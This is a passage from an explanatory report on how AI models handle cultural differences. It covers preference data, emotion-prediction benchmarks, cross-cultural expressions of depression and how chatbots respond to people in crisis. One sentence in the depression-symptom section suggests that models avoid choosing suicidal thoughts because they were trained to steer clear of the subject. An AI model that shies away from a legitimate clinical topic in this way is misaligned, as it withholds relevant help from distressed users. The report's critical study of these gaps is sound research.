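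They then tested whether the wider range made preferences easier to learn. An AI judge acted as the rater and always chose, for example, the more traditional answer to a PRISM request. Llama models trained on its choices among ordinary answers barely learned its preference, winning about half of their head-to-head comparisons with the original model, as they would by chance. Models trained on its choices among the more varied answers won about 70 to 90 percent of the time. Answers from one model told to vary them worked better for this training than answers from 21 models that had not been told to, so the models could already write such answers but seldom did.

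The training populations at this stage are therefore the raters, but other people limit what the raters can teach. They choose which model writes the options, and they may also write guidelines on what counts as a good answer. Clients do this for many data workers in Kenya, whereas PRISM let participants judge for themselves. There can be surprisingly few raters. The oldest dataset in the table is one Anthropic released in 2022.

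| | Anthropic's 2022 dataset | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English (percent) | 0 | 1 | 66 |

In the 2022 dataset, each rater made an average of almost 1,500 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues then used the more varied answers to collect a new dataset, Community Alignment. Its raters came from the same five countries as the YouGov survey and earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. For 2,582 of the requests, at least ten people rated the same answers, so developers can see how much people disagree. The new dataset is an improvement, but it still includes nobody from Africa, and a Hindi speaker hired by a data-labelling company is probably not much like one who has never used a chatbot.

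### What preferences leave out

A rater judges an answer moments after reading it. The tired woman might prefer a warm reply about rest to one that tells her to have her heart checked, and only find out later which she needed. Kirk and colleagues warn that when people are short-sighted or lack information, their preferences can conflict with their own interests. Their example is people who want a chatbot to seem human despite evidence that this can do harm.

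A South Korean woman whom Anthropic interviewed had turned to Claude during a quarrel with a friend because it understood her so well. She lost the friend, and later called her choice stupid because she should have talked to the friend instead. She would presumably have rated those conversations highly at the time. This is only one case, and finding out how often this happens would require following users for weeks or months.

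People may not prefer in practice what they say they prefer. In PRISM, the qualities that participants called important beforehand were only weakly related to the reasons they gave for choosing a model after talking to it. The study's design may explain part of this. For example, the models had to keep their answers to about 50 words, which left little room to ask users about their situation. But a developer who relied only on the questionnaire could build a chatbot that its users would not choose.

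All three projects also drew their participants from people who were already online, and most participants in PRISM and all in Anthropic's interviews had used AI before. A sample can match a country's mix of ages and schooling and still leave out people who are rarely online or have never used AI. An Indian farmer's wife who answers polls on her own phone may want different things from a chatbot than a neighbour of the same age and education who has to borrow her son's phone to ask about a chest problem and knows he may read the reply.

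## Tests of whether models predict what people in a given culture feel

If an Indian farmer's wife borrowed her son's phone and he read a chatbot's reply about her chest, she might feel ashamed, or relieved that someone in the family finally knew. To find out which is more likely, researchers could ask other women in her district how they would feel in that situation, then ask a model the same question and compare the answers. Several teams have built tests like this, though mostly with paid online respondents. These tests require a model to infer what somebody else feels, which surveys of values do not.

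### How the tests work

These tests use short scenarios that contain no emotion words. Raters from each country or language group read each scenario and pick an emotion from a list, and the most common choice counts as the correct answer for that group. A model reads the same scenario, sometimes with an added sentence saying that it lives in a particular place, and picks from the same list. Its score for a group is the share of scenarios on which it picks the group's answer. Because the tests are forced-choice, a model can get some answers right by guessing.

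*CULEMO* (Belay, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), one of the first such tests, put 400 questions to raters in Ethiopia, Germany, India, Mexico, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. The questions asked, for example, how you would feel if you did not tip a waiter, or if guests kept their shoes on in your home. At least five people per country chose between joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt and neutral. Most raters worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, but the researchers had to recruit Amharic speakers locally.

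The share of questions on which two countries gave the same answer ranged from 29 percent (Germany and India) to 55 percent (pairs such as Ethiopia and the Emirates). People in four countries felt guilty about not tipping a waiter, while people in Germany and the Emirates felt nothing in particular. OpenAI's GPT-4 predicted guilt in all six countries. Americans and Emiratis said they would be angry if their parents arranged a marriage for them without consulting them, while raters in the other four countries chose neutral, but GPT-4 predicted anger in all six. GPT-4 gave the same answer for every country in six of the seven examples that Belay and colleagues print, even though the prompt named the country each time.

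Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) used AI models to write CEDAR, the test in *Tears or Cheers?*. GPT-4.5 turned statements about customs and manners into about 42,000 scenarios, and another model deleted phrases that gave the emotion away. Three models then guessed what a native speaker of each of seven languages would feel. The researchers kept scenarios for which these guesses differed between languages, favouring those with the widest differences in valence and arousal. At least five native speakers of each language, recruited through Prolific, then labelled each remaining scenario with one of 14 emotions. There were 1,166 scenarios in text and 400 with pictures. In one, you finish your work early and secretly play games at your desk while your colleagues keep working. Speakers of six languages would feel amused, and Japanese speakers would feel embarrassed.

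This way of choosing scenarios makes CEDAR hard on purpose. It leaves out situations where the models predicted that everyone would feel the same, so a low score does not mean that a model usually misjudges people. It also leaves out any situation where that prediction was wrong. Those would be the most worrying mistakes, and finding them would have required paying people to label a sample of the rejected scenarios too.

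### Scores by country and language

GPT-4 matched American raters on 60 percent of the 400 questions when prompted in English. It scored 65 percent for Mexico in Spanish and 40 percent for India in either English or Hindi. For Ethiopia it scored 54 percent in English but only 29 percent in Amharic. The Ethiopian answer key was the same both times, so GPT-4 must have lost those 25 points by reading or answering Amharic badly, not by knowing less about Ethiopians. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 51 percent for Ethiopia in both languages.

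Germany's results do not fit a pattern of accuracy falling with distance from the West. GPT-4 scored only 51 percent for Germany in English, lower than for Ethiopia. But German raters chose "neutral" for 87 percent of the questions, including one about how they would feel if they were accepted as a medical student. A program that always answered "neutral" would have beaten every model in the study for Germany. It would also have scored 58 percent for the Emirates, three points more than GPT-4, and about 50 percent for the United States. The German raters may have been unusually calm, but they may also have taken "neutral" to mean that a situation was acceptable, or clicked through quickly. India's low score is harder to dismiss, since no model scored above 41 percent for India.

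CEDAR included newer models. The table shows how often four of the 17 matched the raters on the text scenarios.

| Language (percent correct) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 57.5 | 61.8 | 53.7 | 55.2 |
| Spanish | 53.0 | 33.6 | 44.6 | 52.9 |
| Arabic | 51.5 | 49.7 | 46.6 | 48.0 |
| Hindi | 51.3 | 44.0 | 47.5 | 49.1 |
| Swahili | 46.5 | 38.3 | 50.4 | 38.1 |
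| Chinese | 43.1 | 47.5 | 40.3 | 43.2 |
| Japanese | 36.3 | 29.6 | 43.0 | 37.2 |

All four models scored highest in English, and all four scored lower in Japanese than in Swahili. Poverty and a shortage of online text don't explain this on their own, because Swahili should then have come last and Japanese near the top. Cultural distance from the United States might explain the low Japanese scores, but East Africa is presumably not much closer.

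The Japanese raters were also about as consistent as the English raters. Two more native speakers per language labelled 100 of the scenarios, and their agreement with the answer key was 0.88 in both languages, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Embarrassment accounts for much of the problem. Japanese raters chose it for 326 of the 1,166 scenarios, about twice as often as English speakers did. All 17 models chose it less often than the raters across the seven languages. In Japanese, raters chose either embarrassment or sadness for 34 percent of scenarios, and the models typically chose the two about 20 percentage points less often. A program that answered "embarrassment" every time would have scored 28 percent in Japanese, almost as much as Claude.

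Translation could be partly responsible. The Japanese option, *hazukashisa*, covers shyness and shame as well as embarrassment, so it suits more situations than the English word. But the Spanish option, *vergüenza*, is similarly broad, and Spanish speakers chose it for only 187 scenarios.

The selection of scenarios may also have lowered the Japanese scores. Claude and Gemini were two of the three models that helped choose the scenarios. If they often made odd guesses about Japanese speakers, those guesses would have made the languages seem to differ, and the test would have included too many scenarios on which these two models were wrong about Japan. GPT-4o, which did not help choose the scenarios, did somewhat better in Japanese than in Chinese. But Qwen didn't help choose them either, and Japanese was its worst language, so selection is probably not the whole explanation.

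The raters in both tests judged imaginary events, and the answer key records only what most of them chose. *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* (Turdubaeva and Lee, 2026) used real events instead. In the 1990s, psychologists had asked students in many countries to describe times when they felt joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust, shame and guilt. The correct answer is the emotion the student was describing, even if other people would have felt something different. The researchers took 350 of these events from each of 15 countries, all translated into English, and had six models pick one of the seven emotions for each.

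The models did well for Austria, Brazil, Spain and Malawi and badly for China and Zambia. GPT-4o reached 81 percent for Austrian events and 80 percent for Malawian ones when it answered as a person from that country, but averages for the hardest countries were as low as 62 percent. Malawi and Zambia are poor neighbours with little text online, so the large difference between them is strong evidence that something other than distance affects these scores. Perhaps students in one country wrote more detailed descriptions, or their translators were more careful. The descriptions have also been public for years, so the models may have seen some of them, with the answers, during training.

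### Which feelings the models confuse

The models' mistakes on the students' events were mostly what we would expect from the experiments on faces. Every model recognised joy very well. The most common mistakes were between guilt and shame and between anger and disgust, and disgust was the hardest emotion overall. But the models also called many angry, disgusted or ashamed students sad. Sadness involves much less arousal than anger, so arousal helped the models less than valence did.

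Belay and colleagues also had the models answer the 400 questions by choosing only between positive, negative and neutral, which is a rough test of whether gaps between populations shrink when the options are less alike. In English, GPT-4's score rose from 60 to 67 percent for the United States and from 40 to 58 percent for India, so the gap between them fell from 20 points to 9. One would expect this if GPT-4 could tell that Indians would be upset but not whether they would be angry or guilty. But the gaps for Ethiopia and the Emirates were small to begin with and hardly changed, and Germany's grew, so the results are only weak evidence that gaps shrink when the options are less alike.

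On CEDAR, models tended to predict livelier feelings than people reported. Claude chose anger almost three times as often as the raters did, and GPT-4o chose amusement more than twice as often. Both chose contentment and embarrassment too rarely. A chatbot that mistakes embarrassment for anger might encourage a person to confront someone they would rather avoid.

Feelings that people deliberately hide are especially hard for models to identify. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, wrote a 480-item test of emotional intelligence in Chinese and English and gave it to nine models. In one item, Mary learns that her husband has been deleting his messages to an ex-girlfriend. He says he was clearing his phone's memory, and she replies that he and his ex seem to be chatting so happily that perhaps she should leave them to it. The correct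 answer is that she is dissatisfied and angry. On hidden emotions, GPT-5 scored 58 percent in Chinese and 32 percent in English, and no model exceeded 38 percent in English. However, the models had to choose from 62 emotions, and answers close to the correct one counted as wrong. For example, most models said a junior employee's pointed question showed grievance, when the correct answer was aversion or dissatisfaction.

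All nine models scored higher in Chinese than in English on the test's questions about recognising and reasoning about emotions. This includes the four American models, which presumably learned from far more English than Chinese. The gap is more likely to exist because the researchers work in Shanghai and Beijing and chose the emotion labels partly for their relevance to Chinese than because GPT-5 understands Chinese people better than Americans. An English speaker might interpret Mary's remark differently from a Chinese expert, and some of the hints may have been lost in translation.

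The same thing could have happened in reverse in the other tests. The 400 questions and the CEDAR scenarios both existed in English before anyone translated them, so some of the models' advantage in English may come from the tests rather than from a better understanding of English speakers. To check this, researchers could write a third of the scenarios in each of Swahili, Japanese and English, translate each set into the other two languages, and see whether models do best in each language on the scenarios first written in it.

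### Playing a person and predicting one

*Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people in the United States, Mexico and Chile, and found a large error about the population that models should predict best. The human data came from an existing study of 598 people, about 200 from each country. The Americans, whom the researchers call European Americans, were all white and non-Hispanic. All participants rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they would express various emotions while talking with friends and family about four situations, such as doing badly in an exam or hearing good news about a friend.

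Eight of these emotions fell into two groups. Engaging emotions (friendly feelings, closeness, guilt and shame) tie people to one another. Disengaging emotions (pride, self-esteem, anger and frustration) assert the individual. European Americans expressed the disengaging emotions more strongly overall, while Latin Americans expressed the engaging ones more strongly. Latin Americans were also more expressive in general.

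Six models answered the same questions 190 times each while playing a person from each country. All six correctly portrayed Latin Americans as expressing engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones. But they portrayed European Americans the same way, when the people surveyed showed the opposite pattern. Three of the six wrongly portrayed European Americans as more expressive overall than Latin Americans, and only two got this comparison right.

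To compare the full range of ratings and not just averages, the researchers used the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of points that ratings would have to move to turn one set into the other. They also calculated how many of the six ratings each group effectively used:

e<sup>−Σ p<sub>i</sub> ln p<sub>i</sub></sup>

where p<sub>i</sub> is the share of answers that gave rating i. The result is 6 if a group uses all six ratings equally often and 1 if everyone gives the same rating. European Americans effectively used 4.94 ratings, and the models playing them used 2.79. For Mexico the figures were 5.26 and 3.3, and for Chile 5.26 and 3.23. The models' ratings were also more like one another's (an average correlation of 0.72) than like people's (0.47).

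Such uniform answers are a serious problem for researchers who want to replace survey respondents with models, but they are weaker evidence about whether the models understand people. The prompt described the American only as a white citizen who was born and lives in the United States. Someone guessing this stranger's rating 190 times could sensibly give the same answer every time. Uniformity would matter more if the models kept giving that answer after being told that the man was shy or had just quarrelled with his father, but this study did not give them such details.

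As with the survey answers, role play may have hidden some of the models' knowledge. Chatbots are trained to be warm and agreeable, which could make any character they play sound friendly. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, and another of their experiments partly supports it. They described a situation and an emotion, then asked the models directly whether a European American or a Latin American would express the emotion more strongly. Four of the six now usually chose the Latin American, including all three that had got this wrong when playing the two people. These models therefore had some knowledge of the difference that didn't show in their role play.

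The explanation is incomplete, because asking the models directly did not correct the other error. When the models chose between an engaging and a disengaging emotion for a European American, five of the six still chose the engaging one more often. Only Gemini correctly chose the disengaging one more often, 55 percent of the time. A shortage of text about white Americans cannot be the reason, so models can misjudge even people who are very similar to their training populations.

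### What raises the scores

*ArtECulture* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested the most recent models in these studies, using paintings. Native speakers of English, Chinese and Arabic looked at 6,792 artworks and chose the emotion each one evoked. A picture of a solitary figure watching the moon made Chinese speakers sad, while English and Arabic speakers felt content. The most common choice was the same in all three groups for only 14 percent of the artworks.

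The best of 16 models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, matched English speakers' reactions to paintings 59 percent of the time, Chinese speakers' 51 percent and Arabic speakers' 40 percent. GPT-5.5 scored 59, 42 and 32 percent, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59, 51 and 33 percent. Arabic speakers agreed with one another about as often as English speakers did, so disagreement among viewers can't explain the lower Arabic scores. Reacting to a painting is not much like reacting to a bereavement, but the results show that a gap between populations can persist in models much newer than GPT-4.

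Chen and colleagues tried several ways to improve the scores. The table shows what each did for one model, Qwen3.6-27B.

| Matches with viewers (percent) | English speakers | Chinese speakers | Arabic speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt in the viewers' language | 57.6 | 38.7 | 38.0 |
| Prompt in English | 57.6 | 49.6 | 37.9 |
| Added knowledge, viewers' language | 58.8 | 63.9 | 44.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 67.2 | 76.9 | 61.6 |

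Writing the prompt in the viewers' own language lowered the score for Chinese speakers by 11 points, which accounts for more than half of the gap between them and English speakers. It made no difference for Arabic speakers, so the prompt language can't be the cause of their gap.

In other tests, too, local-language prompts seldom helped and sometimes did harm. GPT-4 did much worse in Amharic than in English, the same in Hindi and slightly better in Spanish. On CEDAR's Japanese picture scenarios, a Gemma model scored 30 percent with Japanese instructions, 44 percent with English ones and 39 percent with Arabic ones. Arabic instructions probably add no information about Japan, so the Japanese ones must have made the task harder for the model.

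In the study of social emotions, prompting in English instead of Spanish for Mexico and Chile brought all six models closer to the human patterns. Bhattacharyya and colleagues think models may store more of their knowledge about Latin Americans in English. But the improvement came mainly in comparisons between Latin Americans and European Americans, and the prompts for European Americans were always in English. If a model gives lower ratings in Spanish, using English for both groups would correct the comparison without drawing on any knowledge of Mexico or Chile.

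Despite these results, users may still be better off writing to chatbots in their own language. The researchers had already translated every scenario, whereas a woman who writes in Swahili would have to find English words for her own feelings and could lose more than the model gained. A developer could have the model read her message in Swahili but reason in English, and test whether this helps.

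Naming the country has a small effect. With English prompts, adding "You live in Ethiopia" raised GPT-4's score for Ethiopia from 48 to 54 percent. The equivalent sentence raised its score for India from 37 to 40 percent and didn't change its score for the Emirates. Belay and colleagues write that naming the country raised GPT-4's score in Hindi by 21 points, but their tables show 41 percent without the country and 40 percent with it. For the students' events, having the model play a person from the student's country helped only in some cases. Mistral did slightly better on Chinese events when it played a Brazilian than when it played a Chinese person.

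Adding knowledge about each group helped more. Chen and colleagues listed things that appear in the artworks, such as a full moon or a crane, and counted how often pictures containing each one evoked each emotion in each group. A model then wrote explanations of the connections between these things and the emotions. For each new picture Qwen judged, a program looked up the relevant entries and added them to the prompt. This raised Qwen's overall score from 45 to 56 percent. The same method raised GPT-5.5's score from 42 to 61 percent for Chinese speakers, but only from 32 to 38 percent for Arabic speakers.

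Random entries also raised Qwen's overall score, to 49 percent, and entries about the wrong group raised it to 50 percent, probably because any entries show which emotions are common answers on the test. Knowledge of the right culture can therefore explain only about half of the 11-point gain.

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a particular task, worked best. After learning from other artworks in the collection, Qwen matched the most popular answer of Chinese speakers about as often as an individual Chinese viewer did, and the gap between English and Arabic speakers fell from 20 points to 6. So the model had predicted Arabic speakers' reactions poorly because it had seen too few examples of them, not because they were inherently hard to predict. Here it had tens of thousands of labels to learn from, but developers have far fewer for most populations.

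Some of what the model learned carried over to CEDAR's picture scenarios, where its combined score in English, Chinese and Arabic rose from 29 to 43 percent. But fine-tuning also made its explanations half as long and more generic, and native speakers in all three groups usually preferred the original model's explanations.

### Naming a feeling and responding to it

The emotional intelligence test also included conversations. Judges compared pairs of replies to the same troubled user, and Lv and colleagues used the wins and losses to calculate Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. GPT-5 had the second-highest score of the nine models for recognising and reasoning about emotions in Chinese, but its Chinese replies were rated lowest. Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a much lower recognition score, came second for its replies in Chinese and first for those in English.

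In one conversation, a wife had prepared a candlelit dinner for her wedding anniversary. Her husband came home late without a present, although he had reminded a colleague about the colleague's wife's birthday the week before. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings and then listed possible solutions. Doubao, the Chinese model that ranked first in Chinese, pointed out that her husband had remembered a colleague's occasion and forgotten hers. The judges preferred replies like Doubao's, but they were rating replies to someone else's problem. A wife who already knew why she was hurt might have found GPT-5's suggestions about how to raise it with him more useful.

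## Recognising distress that is described in other ways

Emotion tests give a model a list of feelings to choose from, and psychiatrists also work from a list. The best known is the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). Its current edition, DSM-5, defines major depression by nine symptoms, such as low mood, loss of interest, tiredness and thoughts of death. A diagnosis requires at least five of them for two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest. Someone who describes her suffering in other terms may not seem depressed to a doctor who relies on the manual, or to a chatbot that learned from it.

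### The category fallacy

Around 1980, psychiatrists in China seldom diagnosed depression and instead diagnosed neurasthenia, or weak nerves, which covers tiredness, pain, dizziness and poor sleep. The American psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman studied 100 neurasthenia patients at a clinic in Hunan for *Neurasthenia and depression* (1982) and found that 87 met the DSM's criteria for major depression. Their main complaints were headaches (90 percent), insomnia (78 percent) and dizziness (73 percent), according to *Beyond "somatization" and "psychologization"* (Dere, Sun and colleagues, 2013). Only 9 percent reported a depressed mood.

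The Chinese doctors had not necessarily been missing depression, because finding people who meet the criteria for a diagnosis does not show that the diagnosis fits. Kleinman had already warned against assuming that a diagnosis developed in one culture must fit another, a mistake he called the category fallacy. A psychiatrist from Hunan could have found plenty of tired people with headaches in Boston who met the criteria for neurasthenia, without proving that depressed Bostonians really had neurasthenia. A better check would start from the complaints people make locally and see which ones occur together and what relieves them.

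*Transcultural Psychiatry* reports that critics accused the psychiatrist Julian Leff of the same fallacy. Leff took a Western list of emotion concepts to non-Western communities, found that their languages distinguished fewer of them than English does, and inferred that the people were less psychologically differentiated. By the same reasoning, a researcher who tested English speakers on Ifaluk concepts such as *fago* and *song* could have concluded that the English were less differentiated.

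Kleinman judged that antidepressants substantially improved the symptoms of 70 percent of his patients with major depression. But a smaller share of them sought less help afterwards, and a far smaller share felt that their problems at work, at school or in the family had eased. For three quarters of the patients, the social meaning and uses of the illness mainly concerned work. A doctor who recognised only the depression could therefore have treated a real illness without addressing the patient's main problem. Politics probably affected the diagnosis too. According to Points History, a history blog, a withdrawn, depressed person under Mao could seem to lack faith in the revolution, whereas bodily complaints were acceptable.

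Diagnoses also spread between countries. Neurasthenia reached China only in the 1920s and 1930s, according to *The Excitations and Suppressions of the Times*. Depression has since become a familiar idea there, according to *Political Depression and the Afterlives of Neurasthenia*. *The Effectiveness of Somatization in Communicating Distress* cites a 1993 survey in which only 16 of 19,223 Chinese people reported ever having had depression, and a later survey in the city of Shenzhen in which 6.5 percent did. The surveys covered different places, so they can't show how much depression increased.

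*The similarity of the structure of DSM-IV criteria for major depression* compared depressed women from China, the United States and Europe. If the symptoms go together in much the same way in all three places, the diagnosis probably describes something real in China too. But a study of women with depression can't show how many distressed women the diagnosis leaves out.

### Thinking too much

Speakers of Shona, the main language of Zimbabwe, may say that a troubled person has *kufungisisa*, or "thinking too much". *"Thinking a Lot" Among the Khwe of South Africa* notes that the term can name both a symptom and a cause of emotional illness, and that DSM-5 now lists it as an idiom of distress. *Thinking too much* (Kaiser, Haroz and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 138 publications that mention such an idiom, including 60 from Africa and 41 from Southeast Asia.

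The thoughts were often about a husband's infidelity, debts, a sick child or a death. Of the 53 publications that named a cause, 37 mentioned troubled relationships and 36 mentioned money or other barriers outside the person's control. Many also described physical effects, most often headaches, tiredness and trouble sleeping.

The idiom "thinking too much" overlaps with depression but is not the same thing. When researchers described a depressed person to local people and asked what was wrong, "thinking too much" was a typical answer. But some people gave the same answer about a person with schizophrenia, and others used it for ordinary problems that they did not consider an illness.

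The similar English phrase "I'm overthinking this" could mislead a model, because it usually describes a minor habit. In 14 of the publications, people believed that thinking too much could kill, sometimes through suicide. A woman in Harare who types "I am thinking too much" might be worried about school fees or might be in danger, and a model should find out which before offering breathing exercises.

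A way of describing distress can also include advice on how to handle it. One Sudanese refugee recalled that people told him to forget what he had heard so that he might live. A chatbot that encouraged him to describe his memories in detail would be recommending something they thought could kill him. There might be good reasons to recommend it, but the chatbot would need information about the disagreement to explain them.

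### Complaints that the manual lacks

*How is depression experienced around the world?* (Haroz, Ritchey and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 138 studies in which people described depression through interviews or similar methods. The studies covered 170 populations and 77 nationalities or ethnic groups. Only seven of the 15 most common features were DSM-5 criteria for major depression. People rarely mentioned two of the DSM-5 criteria, poor concentration and being physically agitated or slowed down.

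*Adolescent perspectives on depression as a disease of loneliness*, a study of young people in urban Nepal, reprints the review's figures for non-Western populations.

| Complaint | Non-Western populations (percent) | DSM-5 criterion for depression |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness or low mood | 68 | Yes |
| Tiredness | 63 | Yes |
| Poor sleep | 63 | Yes |
| Loneliness or isolation | 52 | No |
| Appetite or weight problems | 50 | Yes |
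| Crying a lot | 46 | No |
| Headaches | 45 | No |
| Suicidal thoughts | 44 | Yes |
| Thinking too much | 39 | No |
| Loss of interest | 38 | Yes |
| Anger | 36 | Irritability, in the young only |
| Worthlessness or guilt | 32 | Yes |

Sadness comes first, so the review does not support the idea that only Westerners experience depression as an emotion. But a checklist based on the manual would not ask about loneliness, even though all nine groups or individuals counted in the Nepali study mentioned it. The percentages show what people told researchers in interviews, not how many depressed people have each symptom.

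In *Development and cross-cultural testing of the International Depression Symptom Scale (IDSS)*, Haroz, Bass and colleagues (2017) turned the review into a questionnaire and tried it on 147 patients at clinics in Yangon, Myanmar. The new questionnaire predicted patients' difficulty with everyday tasks better than a standard nine-item questionnaire did alone. Some of this advantage may come from having three times as many questions.

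The scale also included questions about a heavy, weak or painful heart, because people in some countries describe sadness that way. Interviewers asked 60 of the patients what some of the questions meant to them. Fifteen found "feeling weakness in your heart" difficult to understand, and people generally thought pressure or pain in the heart was a sign of a medical problem. They attributed stomach pain to illness or spicy food.

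### Why people report bodily symptoms

Psychiatrists call it somatization when a patient presents emotional distress as a physical problem. In a 2001 study by Parker and colleagues, which Dere and colleagues summarise, 60 percent of Malaysian Chinese patients with depression named a bodily symptom as their main complaint, compared with 13 percent of Australians of European descent. Yet both groups ticked bodily and psychological symptoms when they filled in a questionnaire.

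The difference has three common explanations. People may feel depression more in the body, which Lutz's account would allow in the case of Levy's "sick" Tahitians. They may feel much the same as Westerners but avoid mentioning emotions because mental illness is considered shameful. Or the difference may depend on who asks and how.

Ryder and colleagues tested the last explanation in 2008 by questioning 175 Chinese and 107 Euro-Canadian psychiatric outpatients in three ways. Chinese patients reported more bodily symptoms in an open interview, but the gap shrank considerably once the researchers adjusted for age, education and similar differences. Chinese patients also reported more in a structured interview with a clinician they did not know. The two groups reported bodily symptoms equally on a written questionnaire. If Chinese patients had more bodily symptoms, they should have reported more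 on the questionnaire too.

A study of 1,146 patients in 14 countries by Simon and colleagues supports the same conclusion. The balance of bodily and psychological symptoms was similar in every country, but patients at walk-in clinics were more likely to present bodily symptoms than patients visiting their regular doctor. Patients may mention only a headache to a doctor they don't know, but also talk about their marriage with a family doctor. They may also expect to be treated sooner for a physical complaint. Shame could also explain why people tell strangers less, and neither study rules it out.

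Dere and colleagues reanalysed the Chinese and Canadian data symptom by symptom. Chinese patients were about as likely as Canadians to mention a depressed mood without prompting. Canadians reported more oversleeping and overeating, which are bodily symptoms that earlier studies had usually left out. The larger and more consistent difference was that Westerners reported more psychological symptoms, so Westerners may be the unusual group. *Depression among Asian Americans* also describes an experiment in which depressed East Asians cried more at a sad film than those who were not depressed.

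In *Cultural Dimensions of Depression in Bangladesh*, Selim (2010) described a depressed person to villagers in Bangladesh. Hardly anyone knew *bishonnota*, the word for depression that an earlier survey had used. The villagers called the problem *chinta rog*, or worry illness. They mentioned bodily symptoms first, and talked about sadness as well when Selim asked more.

It isn't obvious whether a chatbot is more like the stranger at the walk-in clinic or the questionnaire. People might be more open with it because it cannot gossip, but a son may read the conversation. Either way, the tired woman's message about her chest probably describes only the part of her problem that she considered suitable for a first message.

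### Which symptoms models expect

Sakai, An and colleagues (2025), in *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?*, tested whether models would reproduce the pattern that clinicians had reported. They told each model to answer as an American, Canadian, Australian, Japanese, Chinese or Indian person with depression, and to pick symptoms from a list of 14 based on DSM-5. Five of the symptoms were bodily, such as tiredness and poor sleep, and nine were psychological. The model picked one, three or five symptoms, and some prompts told it to consider the person's culture. The researchers ran each version 100 times and calculated

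P(bodily | Eastern) − P(bodily | Western)

where each P is the share of a group's chosen symptoms that were bodily. A positive result matches the clinical pattern.

They tried six models but could analyse only five, because a model specialised in mental health failed to give valid answers. They tested each of the five in English with two kinds of prompt, asking it to pick one, three or five symptoms, which made 30 settings. Only three settings matched the clinical pattern, all of them when the model had to pick a single symptom. When it picked three or five, the difference between Eastern and Western characters was usually tiny.

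Using Japanese, Chinese or Hindi for the Eastern characters brought the answers closer to the pattern in 15 of the 30 settings, as expected by chance, and had no significant effect overall (p = 0.90). It brought the answers significantly closer for one model, a small version of DeepSeek, but moved GPT-4o's answers further from the pattern in every setting.

The models mostly chose the same few symptoms whatever the nationality. In English, they picked tiredness 62 percent of the times they could have, depressed mood 59 percent and loss of interest 39 percent. Poor sleep reached only 15 percent, although it is among the most common complaints in the worldwide review. The models almost never picked suicidal thoughts, perhaps because developers train them to avoid the subject.

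These results are weak evidence about the best current models. Four of the five models tested had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the fifth, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. The symptom list also left out headaches, dizziness and pain, so the models could not choose these complaints, which Kleinman's patients had reported. Choosing several symptoms from a list is more like filling in a questionnaire than talking to a doctor. Chinese and Canadian patients had reported bodily symptoms equally on a questionnaire, so it is unclear how large a difference the models should have shown. Picking one symptom is closer to naming a main complaint, where Parker found a large gap.

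The target itself is also flawed, more deeply, because a model could match it perfectly by assuming that every depressed Chinese user has a bodily complaint. If a Chinese man wrote that he had felt worthless since his divorce, that model might ask about his stomach. Sakai and colleagues suggest that chatbots could emphasise bodily symptoms for users from Eastern countries, but 40 percent of Parker's Malaysian Chinese patients named some other kind of main complaint. Migration makes nationality or ethnicity an even poorer guide. Rickford, Ramasawmy and colleagues (2026) undertook their review, *Understanding Depression Symptom Heterogeneity in South Asian Minority Groups*, because it was unknown whether the higher rates of bodily symptoms in South Asia also occur among South Asians living in English-speaking countries.

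Sakai and colleagues warn that AI systems may overlook culturally specific expressions, citing a comparison of depression detection on Twitter across cultures by Abdelkadir and colleagues (2024). Most recent work on chatbots in a crisis uses invented users. A more useful test would give a model real messages from people whom local clinicians had assessed, and count how many distressed people it missed in each language.

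### Spotting distress and acting on it

*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, TIME, October 2026) reports that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer people to help. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, gives detailed figures on this. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 English conversations about suicide and self-harm, along with a checklist of what a good reply to each should do. A panel of three AI judges marked the replies of 25 models, and agreed with clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another.

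Weighted by importance, the median model met 82.5 percent of the criteria for recognising the crisis, but only 70.3 percent of those for pointing to help and 46 percent of those for calming the situation. In 35.3 percent of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it still missed at least one step the clinicians wanted, such as naming a particular service. The share ranged from 15.9 percent for the best model to 69.6 percent for the worst.

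That is less alarming than it sounds, because the models mostly gave incomplete help rather than none. When the researchers examined 200 of these conversations, 94.5 percent offered some route to human help and 77 percent named a crisis line or emergency service. Longer replies also tended to score higher, though a desperate person may not be able to take in a long reply.

The models' standard for a good reply may also have differed from the clinicians'. Rein and colleagues showed a model its own reply next to one that met a criterion its own had failed. The model usually preferred its own, although it could identify the reply that met the criterion once told what the criterion was. If a model leaves out a crisis line for this reason, its developer needs to decide whether the model's standard or the clinicians' is right, rather than make the model better at spotting distress.

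The clinicians agreed least about recognition. They differed over whether a reply must name the distress or can show through its content that the model has recognised it. Among people who consider it rude to tell others what they feel, showing recognition without naming the distress could be better, but such a reply would lose marks on a checklist that requires naming. The steps for getting help are also based on American services, so a reply that scores well could give a woman in rural Kenya a telephone number that does not work there.

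Models are worse at recognising subtle signs of distress than obvious ones. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports on 300 role plays about suicide that the company Mpathic designed with 50 clinicians. Six leading models mostly avoided dangerous answers but had trouble when the risk was subtle or emerged gradually. In August 2026 the AI evaluator Transluce published results from over 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model versions. Newer models responded much better than older ones to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes struggled with less clear cases, such as role play about suicide.

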